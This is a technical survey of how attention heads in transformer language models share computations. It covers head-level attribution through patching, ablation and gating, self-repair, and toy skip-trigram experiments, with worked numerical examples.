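# Activation-based decomposition of attention layers and the problem of computations spread over several heads

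## How an attention layer works and what it means for heads to share a computation

An attention layer is the part of a transformer that moves information between positions in a text. Transformers are the neural networks behind current large language models, and they process text as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each attention layer consists of several attention heads, which run in parallel, each with its own learned weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to reverse-engineer trained networks into algorithms a person can follow, long used the single head as their unit of study. This works well for some heads, which do one recognisable thing. But other heads do several unrelated things, and some computations are spread over several heads. Researchers have therefore looked for better units, mostly by analysing the layer's activations, the numbers it produces while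 it processes text. Results so far are mixed, partly because of the layer's arithmetic.

### One layer, step by step

A transformer keeps a vector at every token position, called the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token, and each layer reads from it through a matrix and adds its output back. Attention layers alternate with MLP layers, which transform each position's vector separately, so only attention moves information between positions. The usual formulation comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021), which rearranged the standard equations to make them easier to read.

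Write $x_t$ for the residual vector at position $t$, which receives information, and $x_s$ for the vector at a position $s$ that is earlier than $t$ or equal to it. Head $h$ multiplies $x_t$ by a matrix $W_Q^h$ to get a query, and $x_s$ by a matrix $W_K^h$ to get a key. The dot product of the two is the attention score:

$$z^h_{t,s} = (W_Q^h x_t)^\top (W_K^h x_s) = x_t^\top (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h\, x_s$$

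This is a bilinear form, meaning that the score is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. So if $x_t$ and $x_s$ are each a sum of ten meaningful parts, the score is a sum of a hundred pairwise terms. Real models also normalise the vectors first and rescale the score, which the formula leaves out. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) gives the version for rotary position embeddings, a common scheme that puts a rotation matrix between $(W_Q^h)^\top$ and $W_K^h$. The rotation depends on the distance between the positions, so the same two vectors can score high when they are neighbours and low when they are far apart.

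Next, a softmax turns the scores for position $t$ into positive weights that sum to one. These weights are the attention pattern:

$$A^h_{t,s} = \frac{\exp(z^h_{t,s})}{\sum_{u \le t} \exp(z^h_{t,u})}$$

Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three positions become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Adding 10 to all three scores leaves the weights unchanged. A score matters only relative to the other scores for the same query, which makes it hard to explain one score at a time.

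The head then computes a value vector $W_V^h x_s$ for each position, averages the values using the pattern as weights, and multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O^h$. Code usually stacks the averages from all heads and applies one large output matrix to the stack. Elhage and colleagues point out that cutting this large matrix into one block per head gives exactly the same result as a sum:

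$$\text{attn}(x)_t = \sum_h \sum_{s \le t} A^h_{t,s}\; W_O^h W_V^h\, x_s$$

There is no approximation here. The output of an attention layer is the sum of what its heads write.

In these formulas, the matrix product $W_{QK}^h = (W_Q^h)^\top W_K^h$, called the head's QK circuit, determines where the head attends. The product $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$, called the OV circuit, determines what the head moves from the positions it attends to. To show that the two are separable, Elhage and colleagues suggest running a model twice, recording every attention pattern in the first run and forcing the same patterns in the second. With the patterns frozen, the layer is a linear function of its input, because all of its nonlinearity is in how the patterns are computed. Many later methods also freeze the patterns, which makes the OV circuit much easier to study but doesn't explain how the patterns arise.

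### Why researchers started with heads

The exact sum is a good argument for studying heads one at a time. Heads in a layer don't receive each other's output, and each adds its contribution separately. Heads are also small enough that two of them can easily write to directions that don't overlap. Elhage and colleagues give 64 or 128 dimensions as typical for a head, compared with hundreds to tens of thousands for the residual stream. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 heads per layer for the small research model Pythia-160M and 32 for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B.

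It also helped that the first heads people understood had simple functions. A previous-token head puts most of its attention on the token before the current one. An induction head continues repeated text. If "Harry Potter" appeared earlier and the current token is "Harry", it raises the probability of "Potter". Elhage and colleagues worked out how this happens in a transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. A previous-token head in the first layer writes, at the position of "Potter", a record that the preceding token was "Harry". When "Harry" appears again, its query in the second layer matches the key built from that record, so the induction head attends to "Potter" and copies it.

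*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a behavioural definition. On a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the last occurrence of the current one, and its output must raise the predicted probability that this token comes next. The study covered 34 transformers and more than 50,000 ablations of heads. Ablating a component means removing its contribution, by setting it to zero or to an average, to see what changes. In small models, ablating induction heads greatly reduced in-context learning, the improvement in prediction that comes from having more preceding text. Olsson and colleagues acknowledged that for large models, their evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning was only correlational.

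An induction head depends on what a head in an earlier layer writes, but the two heads don't share a computation because each does a different job. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reserves the word "circuit" for heads that compose across layers in this way. Heads within one layer can't do this because they run in parallel and their outputs are only added together.

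Analyzing heads one at a time can mislead because the layer sums their outputs. In a made-up example, two heads read the same direction of the residual stream and write along the same output direction, the first with strength 1 and the second with strength −0.5. The first head puts 0.6 of its attention on the previous token and 0.4 on the token two back. The second puts 0.2 on the previous token and 0.8 on the token two back. Together they move 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 from the previous token and 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 from the token two back, so along this direction the layer moves information only from the previous token. Someone who studied the second head alone would see it attend mostly to the token two back and would have no reason to connect it with previous-token behaviour.

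Trained networks can end up in this kind of arrangement. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?* describes transformers trained on artificial sequences with several independent hidden factors, where theory specifies the correct computation in advance. The models kept the factors in separate, orthogonal parts of the residual stream. The heads did not have to divide up the same way, because the task constrains only the total they contribute for each factor. Some heads specialised in one factor, some combined with others to handle a single factor, and some contributed to several. Which of these patterns appeared depended on the data, the number of heads and the course of training. Because the tasks are synthetic, these results show that heads can share a computation, but not how common this is in language models.

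### Polysemantic heads, shared computations and superposition

The literature uses a handful of overlapping terms for all this, and some apparent disagreements come from the words.

A *polysemantic head* does several unrelated things in different contexts. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) found a clear example in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. Earlier work had found that the head helps measure the width of a line of text by attending from each newline to a previous one. The model splits years into two tokens, so that 1776 becomes "1" and "776", and the same head also attends from "776" back to "1". It links the pieces of long words too, for instance "ability" back to "interpret". The head's queries, keys and outputs fell into separate clusters for the three behaviours, so they are unlikely to be instances of a single behaviour.

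Luger and colleagues also point out that, in theory, a head like this needn't share anything with other heads. Its output has many dimensions, so it can write each behaviour to a different direction, and the behaviours can be distinguished in later layers from this head's output alone. A single MLP neuron writes along only one direction, so its meanings can be distinguished only in combination with other neurons. Intuitions from neurons are therefore unreliable here.

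A *distributed head computation* is one that several heads carry out jointly, so that no single head's behaviour describes it. Bushnaq and colleagues give an example from a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. One head in the layer they studied is an obvious previous-token head, but other heads in that layer also put substantial attention on the previous token. They split the layer's weights into pieces and found one pair that contributes to this behaviour in many heads. Removing the interaction between the two pieces destroyed attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, so I find it hard to describe the behaviour as the work of one head.

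*Attention head superposition* is a narrower term, which Bushnaq and colleagues reserve for a layer that implements more computations than the number of heads it spreads them over. A layer that spreads each of 12 computations over all 12 of its heads has distributed computation without superposition, whereas spreading 30 computations over the same heads would be superposition. The idea goes back to Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2023), where Adam Jermyn, Chris Olah and Tom Henighan trained toy models on more mutually incompatible token patterns than the models had heads, and found that the models spread each pattern over at least two heads.

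Other authors use the word more loosely. He and colleagues expect "attention superposition" to appear both as one unit spread over several heads and as several units inside one head. Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, in *Progress on Attention*, report significant evidence of attention superposition in real language models, while Luger and colleagues, also at Anthropic, later say they have "no confirmed example in a real LLM". These statements are compatible because the earlier evidence came from comparing how well different trained approximations fit a layer, whereas Luger and colleagues want one worked example of a behaviour that makes little sense in any single head but becomes clear when someone looks at a few heads together.

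By that standard, some heads that clearly work together don't count as sharing a computation. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to break a line in fixed-width text, and found attention heads that help estimate the distance to the line's edge. Luger and colleagues exclude this case because each head is readable by itself, although together the heads do something complex. The previous-token example above would probably be excluded too, since one of its heads is perfectly readable.

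### Learning new units from activations

If heads are unreliable units, one remedy is to learn better ones from data. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained to rebuild an activation vector from a few active entries in a large dictionary. Given a vector $a$, such as the output of an attention layer at one position, a typical SAE computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, a + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{a} = W_{dec}\, f + b_{dec}$$

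where the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training rewards a close match between $\hat{a}$ and $a$ and penalises activity in $f$, so that most entries are zero on any given input. Each entry of $f$ is a feature, with its own direction in $W_{dec}$, and the hope is that it stands for one interpretable property. For shared computations this has an obvious attraction: an SAE trained on the layer's summed output can find a direction without knowing which heads wrote to it.

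A transcoder looks similar but predicts a layer's output from the layer's input, so it replaces the computation as well as describing the result. This works naturally for MLP layers, which handle each position separately. An attention layer's output at one position also depends on earlier positions, so a transcoder for attention needs some way to move information between positions. Much of the difference among the methods is in how they do this.

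Researchers usually judge these networks by their reconstruction error and their L0, the average number of features active at once. A lower L0 means a sparser explanation, but at the same error it does not always mean a better one. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) points out that in the limit a dictionary could assign one entry to every data point, which is extremely sparse and explains nothing. Reconstruction can also be worse than the error suggests. The same review cites an experiment in which OpenAI's GPT-4, with a 16-million-entry dictionary inserted, predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute.

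SAEs and transcoders are activation-based methods, which explain a layer by analysing its activations or by fitting simpler functions to them. Parameter decomposition instead writes the network's weights as a sum of parts, few of which are needed on any given input. Bushnaq and colleagues object that the functions fitted by activation-based methods have a different form from the network itself, which makes them hard to relate to the weights that do the computing. Their objection concerns mechanistic faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches how the network computes its output as well as the output itself. For example, a table of all sums of two-digit numbers agrees with an adding machine on every two-digit problem, but it doesn't describe how the machine adds and can't be used for three-digit problems.

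### What a good decomposition would have to deliver

Jermyn and colleagues split the problem of understanding attention into six questions, which cover superposition across heads, the link between where information moves and what moves, the number of dimensions on the QK and OV sides, spread across layers, and how attention patterns form. For judging a decomposition of a single layer, four requirements capture most of this. A textbook induction head meets all of them:

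| Requirement | Answer for a textbook induction head |
|---|---|
| Name the unit | One head that continues repeated sequences |
| Say where it attends and why | To the token after an earlier copy of the current token, because the key there records the preceding token |
| Say what it moves | The identity of the attended token, which becomes more likely as the next token |
| Say which heads carry it | This head alone within its layer, using keys that an earlier previous-token head prepared |

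The "why" in the second row is hard to establish from individual examples. When Luger and colleagues studied how the line-width head behaves on years, attention patterns and feature-level explanations both fitted a simple rule covering 1000 to 1999. But when they varied the year in a fixed prompt, they found strong attention only up to 1986, a cutoff that the individual examples hadn't revealed. An explanation of where a unit attends should predict its behaviour on unexamined inputs, which a list of typical examples doesn't do.

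What a unit moves may also take more than one direction to describe. A unit that adds a fixed hint about the next word needs one dimension, while copying arbitrary tokens needs many. A method that allows each unit only one output direction will therefore tend to split induction into many small units, even if it is a single computation in the network. Jermyn and colleagues looked for preferred sizes and found a continuous spectrum. They also found signs, some of them weak, that where information moves and what moves are coupled, which is a reason to describe both in the same unit rather than in two separate lists.

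Shared computations make the last requirement necessary. A method can meet it with head loadings, which are weights that measure how much a unit relies on each head. Researchers can test these weights by ablating the heads with large loadings and checking whether the behaviour weakens. The test needs care because a head may appear to play no role in a task only because another head is doing the same job, as Elhage and colleagues noted for one-layer models.

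## Crediting individual heads: patching, ablation and gates on whole heads

Head-level attribution starts from a behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name, and gives each head a score for its contribution. Some methods calculate this score from a single run of the model. Others change a head's output and measure how the behaviour changes. Both kinds are good at finding heads that take part in a computation, but they have trouble dividing the credit among several heads.

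### Reading a head's contribution from the output

At the end of a transformer, a normalisation step rescales the final residual vector, and an unembedding matrix turns it into one score for every possible next token. These scores, called logits, become probabilities after a softmax. Since the residual vector is a sum of everything the layers wrote, each head's share of a logit is easy to calculate. Let $a^h_t$ be what head $h$ writes at the last position, $u_v$ the unembedding direction for token $v$, and $r$ the number that the normalisation divides by. The head's direct logit attribution is

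$$\text{DLA}^h(v) = \frac{u_v^\top a^h_t}{r}$$

A head's output is itself a weighted sum over the positions it attends to, so the attribution can be split further. Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*, used this to credit each source token separately:

$$\text{DLA}^{h,s}(v) = \frac{A^h_{t,s}\; u_v^\top W_{OV}^h\, x_s}{r}$$

The same arithmetic works for any direction, which is how later methods divide a sparse autoencoder feature among heads.

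Direct logit attribution leaves out everything a head does through other components. An early previous-token head can be essential to induction and still score close to zero, because its effect reaches the output through the induction head.

### Changing a head and rerunning the model

Activation patching also captures the indirect effects. It needs a clean prompt on which the behaviour occurs and a reference prompt on which it doesn't, for instance the same sentence with different names. The researcher runs the reference prompt and stores the head's output, then runs the clean prompt with the stored output in place of the original. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP\**, write the effect as

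$$I(h) = \mathcal{L}\big(M(x^{\text{clean}} \mid a^h \leftarrow a^h(x^{\text{noise}}))\big) - \mathcal{L}\big(M(x^{\text{clean}})\big)$$

where $M$ is the model and $\mathcal{L}$ measures the behaviour. A common choice for $\mathcal{L}$ is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus that of a wrong one, and then a negative $I(h)$ means that the head helped. Researchers also patch in the other direction, putting clean activations into a run on the reference prompt to see which ones restore the behaviour.

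Ablation follows the same procedure but replaces the head's output with zeros (zero ablation), an average over a set of prompts (mean ablation) or the output from another prompt (resample ablation). *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022) found that zero ablation gave noisy results, possibly because later components rely on a head's average output as a constant. Mean ablation keeps that constant and removes only what varies between the prompts in the set. If every prompt in the set mentions a name, the mean preserves the information that the head outputs a name but loses which name it is.

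Each patch requires a separate run of the model. That is affordable for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, but not for finer units. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on one prompt of 1,024 tokens. Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, therefore introduced a linear approximation based on gradients:

$$\hat{I}(h) = \big(a^h(x^{\text{noise}}) - a^h(x^{\text{clean}})\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial a^h}\Big|_{\text{clean}}$$

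Two forward passes and one backward pass give estimates for every component at once.

The approximation is poor for queries and keys, because they feed into the softmax. Suppose one position has a score 6 above the combined weight of all the others, so that it receives 99.75% of the attention. The softmax is nearly flat there. If patching the key lowers the score by 6, attention really falls to 50%, but the gradient predicts a fall of only about 1.5 percentage points. An important key can therefore look irrelevant. Kramár and colleagues fix this in their method AtP\* by recomputing the attention pattern exactly and using the gradient only from there on. For a query, the estimate becomes

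$$\hat{I}_Q = \big(A^{\text{patched}} - A^{\text{clean}}\big)^\top \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial A}\Big|_{\text{clean}}$$

Correcting all queries and keys this way costs less than two extra forward passes.

AtP\* also addresses cancellation between a head's direct and indirect effects. If a head has a direct effect of +1.00 and an indirect effect of −0.95, its total effect is 0.05, and a 5% error in the indirect part can reduce the estimate almost to zero. AtP\* repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the absolute values of the results. In an example on Pythia-12B, most of the improvement for attention components came from the softmax correction. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates to choose the top candidates and then patching those properly.

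### Two heads and one answer

Even exact patching can give misleading credit when it tests heads one at a time. Suppose the right answer's logit is the sum of what two heads add, and a rival token has a fixed logit of 1.5:

| Heads present | Each head adds 1 | Each head adds 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2, right answer | 4, right answer |
| Only one | 1, wrong answer | 2, right answer |
| Neither | 0, wrong answer | 0, wrong answer |

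When each head adds 1, removing either one breaks the answer, so each gets full credit, for a total of 200%. When each adds 2, removing either one changes nothing, so neither gets any credit, even though removing both makes the model fail. Single-head ablation therefore overstates individual contributions when heads cooperate and misses them when heads are redundant.

Part of the trouble is the yes-or-no measure. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) warns that accuracy exaggerates changes near a threshold and misses large changes that don't cross one. It recommends the logit difference because most patching effects add up in logits. In the example, removing a head lowers the logit difference by 1 or 2, exactly what that head contributed, but only because the two heads don't affect each other.

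Ablating sets of heads is a more general remedy. Removing both heads shows that the pair matters even when each adds 2, and comparing this with the single removals distinguishes cooperation from redundancy. But the number of sets to test grows quickly. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads, 487,344 triples and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ subsets. Summarising the subsets in one number per head also loses information. The Shapley value, a standard way of sharing credit in game theory, averages a head's effect over every order in which heads could be removed. Measured by accuracy, it gives each head half the credit in both columns, so the total is now correct but cooperation and redundancy look the same.

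### The indirect-object circuit

The best-known case of redundancy in a real model comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is the indirect object, "Mary". Over 100,000 such prompts, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, with an average difference of 3.56.

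Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output with path patching, which replaces a head's output only along chosen routes. Patching just the route from a head to the logits, for example, measures its direct effect while other heads still receive its original output. The resulting circuit has 26 heads in seven classes, and its main steps are as follows:

- Duplicate-token heads and induction heads, the latter relying on previous-token heads, detect that "John" has appeared before.
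- Four S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass this on to the last position, where it steers later heads away from "John".
- Three name movers, heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero), attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

The evidence for the name movers is quite direct. They put 59% of their attention on the indirect object on average. When Wang and colleagues passed name tokens through the heads' OV circuits, the input name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to names in the same way but lower the logits of those names. Wang and colleagues call them negative name movers and speculate that they help keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

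Wang and colleagues then removed all three name movers together, and the logit difference fell by only 5%. After the removal, other heads wrote the right name to the output, and Wang and colleagues selected the eight with the largest effect as backup name movers. Before the removal, four of the eight already behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, and two favoured the subject.

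A head's measured importance depends on which other heads are present, so no single score covers every case. Path patching gives the name movers large positive effects on the output, but ablating the whole group makes them look almost unnecessary. The backup heads look less important in the intact model because their main contribution appears only after other heads are removed.

It also makes a circuit hard to verify. The full circuit kept 87% of the logit difference when everything outside it was removed by mean ablation. A simpler circuit without backup or negative name movers came even closer to the whole model, with a gap of 0.1 instead of 0.46. Matching the output isn't enough to show that a circuit is complete, so Wang and colleagues added a test that requires the circuit and the whole model to stay similar when any subset of the circuit's heads is removed from both. With 26 heads there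 are about 67 million subsets, too many to try. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small discrepancies, but a greedy search for bad cases found subsets with a discrepancy of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. This unusually thorough analysis therefore still missed something that matters once certain heads are removed.

### Self-repair

Wang and colleagues guessed that the backup heads came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, also found compensation in models trained without it. When they ablated one attention layer, another partly compensated.

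Some of the repair comes from the final normalisation rather than from a backup head. The normalisation divides the residual vector by its size, so if removing a head makes the vector smaller, the remaining contributions are scaled up. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) isolates this effect for a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M. That model runs attention and MLP in parallel within each layer, so the final normalisation is the only step after this head that could cause repair. A smaller drop than expected after an ablation is therefore not enough to show that another head does the same job.

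*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) describes compensation as a standing coefficient, a response that is already present when the model runs normally and doesn't need an ablation to set it off. Suppose a later head always subtracts 0.4 from a logit for every 1 that an earlier head adds. Removing the earlier head takes away both the 1 and the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.6. This looks like repair, even though the ablation hasn't switched anything on. On this account, zero, mean and resample ablation remove different amounts of the same signal, and the data determine how much. The experiments covered four instruction-tuned models and the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small.

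Compensation also appears when heads are damaged but still active. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares the logits lost after an intervention with the sum of what the affected heads had contributed. With ten heads ablated in GPT-2 XL, the loss was 0.97 logits smaller than that sum. Compressing the weights of selected heads in Pythia-410M to 4 bits, with deliberately poor calibration, also produced a gap between the two. Contributions measured in an intact model therefore don't reliably predict the effect of changing several heads at once, even when that effect is measured in logits.

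### One gate per head

Testing every subset is impossible, but an optimiser can search for a useful one. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, multiply the output of each head by a gate $G_{\ell,h}$ between 0 and 1, freeze the model's weights, and train only the gates on text from a task. (The next section covers gates of another kind, inside blocks trained to replace an attention layer.) The loss is

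$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x; G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{\ell,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{\ell,h})$$

The first term rewards good predictions. In the second, $\sigma^{-1}$, the inverse sigmoid, increases with the gate, so a positive $\lambda$ nudges gates open and a negative $\lambda$ shut. Nam and colleagues clip this term to keep it weaker than the first.

They need the nudge because a head that doesn't affect the task gives the optimiser no reason to move its gate, and an open gate would then be ambiguous. So they first fit the gates with $\lambda = 0$ and continue from there twice, once with a nudge towards opening, which gives $G^+$, and once with a nudge towards closing, which gives $G^-$. The two results together classify a head:

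| Class | $G^+$ | $G^-$ | Score | Expected effect of ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ | Performance falls |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ | Performance rises |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ | No change |

Nam and colleagues tested this on four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using tasks in syntax, common sense and mathematics. Starting from the gates in $G^+$, they switched heads on and off in order of their scores, and performance changed in the predicted directions. Mathematics used many more heads than the other tasks. On average, 52.6% of heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5 for mathematics, compared with 25.6% for syntax and 27.4% for common sense.

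Repeating the fit with ten random seeds gave the result most relevant to shared computations. For syntax in Llama-3.1-8B, 68.5% of heads facilitated the task in at least one run, but only 1.4% did so in all ten. The figures were 60.3% and 18.7% for common sense, and 75.0% and 25.3% for mathematics. Nam and colleagues conclude that the models contain several subsets of heads that overlap little and are each sufficient for the task. This matches the two-head example. If each head adds 1, both gates have to stay open, but if each adds 2, a nudge towards closing can shut either gate and leave the other open, depending on the path the optimiser takes.

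Some of the variation may come from the optimisation itself, so the percentages are not an exact count of interchangeable heads. Still, a quarter of the heads in Llama-3.1-8B are kept in every mathematics run, so the fits aren't arbitrary. They also agree with earlier patching studies. When Nam and colleagues took each head's highest facilitation score over many runs, heads that those studies had linked to tasks such as producing antonyms scored higher than other heads.

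A variant of the method trains one set of gates to preserve a task in one format and destroy it in another. Nam and colleagues gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct word tasks, such as forming plurals, either as ten worked examples or as a written instruction. They fitted the gates on five tasks and tested them on a sixth. With plurals held out, gates trained to preserve only learning from examples reduced accuracy on examples from 98% to 92% and accuracy on instructions from 98% to zero. Gates trained to do the reverse separated the formats much less cleanly, reducing accuracy on examples to zero but also reducing accuracy on instructions to 21%. So the two formats use partly different heads, and how separable they are depends on the task.

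Gates scale better than a search over subsets because they need only one parameter per head and take minutes to fit. They identify heads that matter together without a hypothesis about what the heads do. But as Nam and colleagues acknowledge, the gates don't reveal what a head computes or why it matters.

### Heads that do several jobs

A single gate also turns everything a head does up or down together, so it can't separate the behaviours of a head that does several things. For example, head 1.4 in a small four-layer transformer without MLPs has three behaviours on computer code. It sometimes attends to the last few tokens, sometimes behaves like an induction head, and sometimes attends from one indented line to another with a larger indentation. All three matter for prediction. Forcing the head to attend only to the start of the text, just at the position where the behaviour occurs, reduced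 the share of correct top predictions from 93% to 25% on induction prompts and from 100% to 4% on indentation prompts. On the previous-token prompts, the share fell only from 100% to 80%, but the average probability of the right token dropped from 0.87 to 0.40.

Someone who tested only one of these prompt types would have given the head a wrong, or at least very incomplete, label. The problem may be widespread, since *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. Wang and colleagues named heads in this same model after their function in a single type of sentence.

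### Facts that several heads add up

Chughtai and colleagues studied factual recall with prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of". They worked mainly with Pythia-2.8b and 106 prompts covering ten relations, and sorted the heads by which part of the prompt their direct contribution to the right answer came from. Subject heads get more than ten times as much of it from the subject ("The Colosseum") as from the relation ("is in the country of"). Relation heads show the reverse, and mixed heads lie in between.

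Subject heads retrieve facts about the subject whether or not the prompt asks for them. Some raise the logit of "basketball" even when the prompt asks which country Michael Jordan is from. When the prompt asks for a country, relation heads raise the logits of many countries at once, mostly regardless of the subject. Neither group needs to identify the answer alone. If the prompt asks which country the Colosseum is in, "Italy" gets a boost from both groups because it is both a fact about the Colosseum and a country. After excluding several components that suppressed the answer, Chughtai and colleagues attributed 18% of the correct answer's logit to subject heads, 24% to relation heads, 27% to mixed heads and 30% to MLP layers.

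To test whether these contributions matter, they removed each group's direct path to the output, so that later components could not compensate. For prompts about countries, the loss rose by 250% without the subject heads' direct paths and by 710% without those of the relation heads. For sports, removing the subject heads' direct paths raised the loss by only 17%, so the balance between the two groups varies considerably between relations.

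The addition can also happen inside a single head. On the prompt about Michael Jordan's sport, the mixed head 22.15 adds 0.40 to "basketball" from the subject tokens and 1.03 from the relation tokens. The relation tokens alone add slightly more to "games" (1.08), but with both sources combined, "basketball" gets 1.43 and "games" 1.35. An attribution for the whole head would hide this, so Chughtai and colleagues split it by source token. They caution that the split could mislead on longer texts, where models store information at intermediate positions, and that the boundaries between their head types are somewhat arbitrary.

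They originally chose factual recall hoping to find attention head superposition, since a model probably stores more kinds of fact than it has heads. Their theoretical example fits three tasks, A, B and C, into two heads. The first head is active in contexts A and B, where it adds 1 to answer A, adds 2 to answer B and subtracts 2 from answer C. The second is active in contexts A and C, where it adds 1 to A, subtracts 2 from B and adds 2 to C. In context A both heads are active, so their effects on B and C cancel and A wins. Only one head is active in each of the other contexts, so the correct answer, B or C, beats A by 2 to 1.

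This scheme requires the right combination of heads to be active for the requested fact, so information about the relation has to reach them. Chughtai and colleagues found too little of this to support the scheme. The subject heads retrieved their facts for almost any relation, and a fairly simple description fitted each type of head. Factual recall in this model is therefore a good example of heads contributing to one answer, but not of superposition. Chughtai and colleagues also suggest that the name movers and negative name movers in GPT-2 small might be one unit spread over several heads. They did not test this, and attribution to single heads would be a poor test because it fixes the units in advance.

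## Toy skip-trigram tasks and gated attention blocks

Better units than heads are hard to find in real language models because nobody knows the correct answer in advance. Researchers therefore trained very small attention layers on artificial tasks, choosing every pattern the layers had to learn. These experiments showed several ways for heads to share a computation, although some early examples turned out to be simpler than they looked. The experiments also led to the gated attention block, an attempt to replace a layer's heads with new heads that don't share computations.

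### Skip trigrams and the limits of one head

Most of these tasks use skip trigrams. A skip trigram has the form A … B C, meaning that C becomes more likely as the next token if the current token is B and A appeared anywhere earlier. Elhage and colleagues introduced the term to describe what heads do in one-layer transformers without MLPs. In one example, a head attends from "K" back to "Israel" and raises the logit of "nes", which continues "Knesset", the name of the Israeli parliament. Here "Israel" is the source, the token the head attends to, and "K" is the destination, the token it attends from.

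One head can store many skip trigrams, but not every combination of them, because the destination affects only the attention weight, not what the OV circuit moves from the source. If the head attends fully to source token A from two destinations, it writes the same vector at both. Attending less from one of them shortens the vector there, but the ranking of the outputs stays the same as long as the rest of the attention goes to positions that contribute nothing.

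Elhage and colleagues found that when a head in a trained model raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay", it also raises the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". It must do so because its effect is the product of two separate factors, how strongly "in" or "at" attends to "keep" and how much "keep" raises "mind" or "bay". *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions* (2025) traces the problem to attention's reliance on interactions between pairs of tokens and proposes a layer with three-way interactions, which could favour "keep the deadline in mind" without also favouring "keep the deadline in bay".

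In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023*, Jermyn, Olah and Henighan built a toy task around OV-incoherent skip trigrams. A set of skip trigrams is OV-incoherent if several destinations attend to the same source but need different outputs. The OV circuit receives only the source, so it can't select the right output for each destination. They trained one-layer transformers on random token sequences in which certain skip trigrams appeared more often than chance. When there were too many of these trigrams for each to have its own head, the transformers shared them between heads.

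### Three outputs from two heads

The way Chughtai and colleagues fitted three tasks into two heads also works for trigrams with a common source. Suppose the source A should lead to output X from destination 1, Y from destination 2 and Z from destination 3, and the layer has only two heads. Head 1 attends to A from destinations 1 and 3, and adds 2 to the logit of X, −2 to Y and 1.5 to Z. Head 2 attends to A from destinations 2 and 3, and adds −2 to X, 2 to Y and 1.5 to Z.

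| Destination | Heads attending to A | X | Y | Z | Top output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Head 1 | 2 | −2 | 1.5 | X |
| 2 | Head 2 | −2 | 2 | 1.5 | Y |
| 3 | Both | 0 | 0 | 3 | Z |

At destination 3, the contributions to X and Y cancel and the contributions to Z add up. If either head is removed, the model no longer predicts Z. Without head 2, for example, the logits are 2 for X and 1.5 for Z, so the model predicts X. Someone who studied head 1 alone would conclude that it predicts X, with Z second, and would not see why it contributes to Z.

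In this arrangement, head 1 always adds its share of Z, so at destination 1 a softmax over these three logits gives X a probability of only 62% and Z 37%. Each head's attention weights must also sum to one, so when a head should contribute nothing, it needs a token to attend to from which it moves nothing, such as a start-of-text token.

The same trick works with more heads. If each head and each pair of heads can carry one output, then $n$ heads can carry $n + n(n-1)/2$ outputs, which is three for two heads and ten for four.

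### A simpler algorithm than expected

When Jermyn, Olah and Henighan published their result, they didn't yet know which algorithm their models had learned. Two months later, in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — July 2023* (2023), Conerly, Jermyn and Olah described a different solution, found in a simpler model with two heads. For the trigrams 0 … 1 → 4 and 0 … 2 → 5, the first head attends from the current token to itself and predicts 4 from 1 and 5 from 2, whether or not a 0 appeared earlier. If there is a 0, the second head attends to it and writes nothing. Otherwise, the second head also attends to the current token and writes the exact negative of the first head's output.

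If a 0 is present, the first head's prediction is unchanged; otherwise, the two heads cancel and every token is equally likely. This lets two heads handle many OV-incoherent trigrams without error, whereas the scheme in the table handles at most three.

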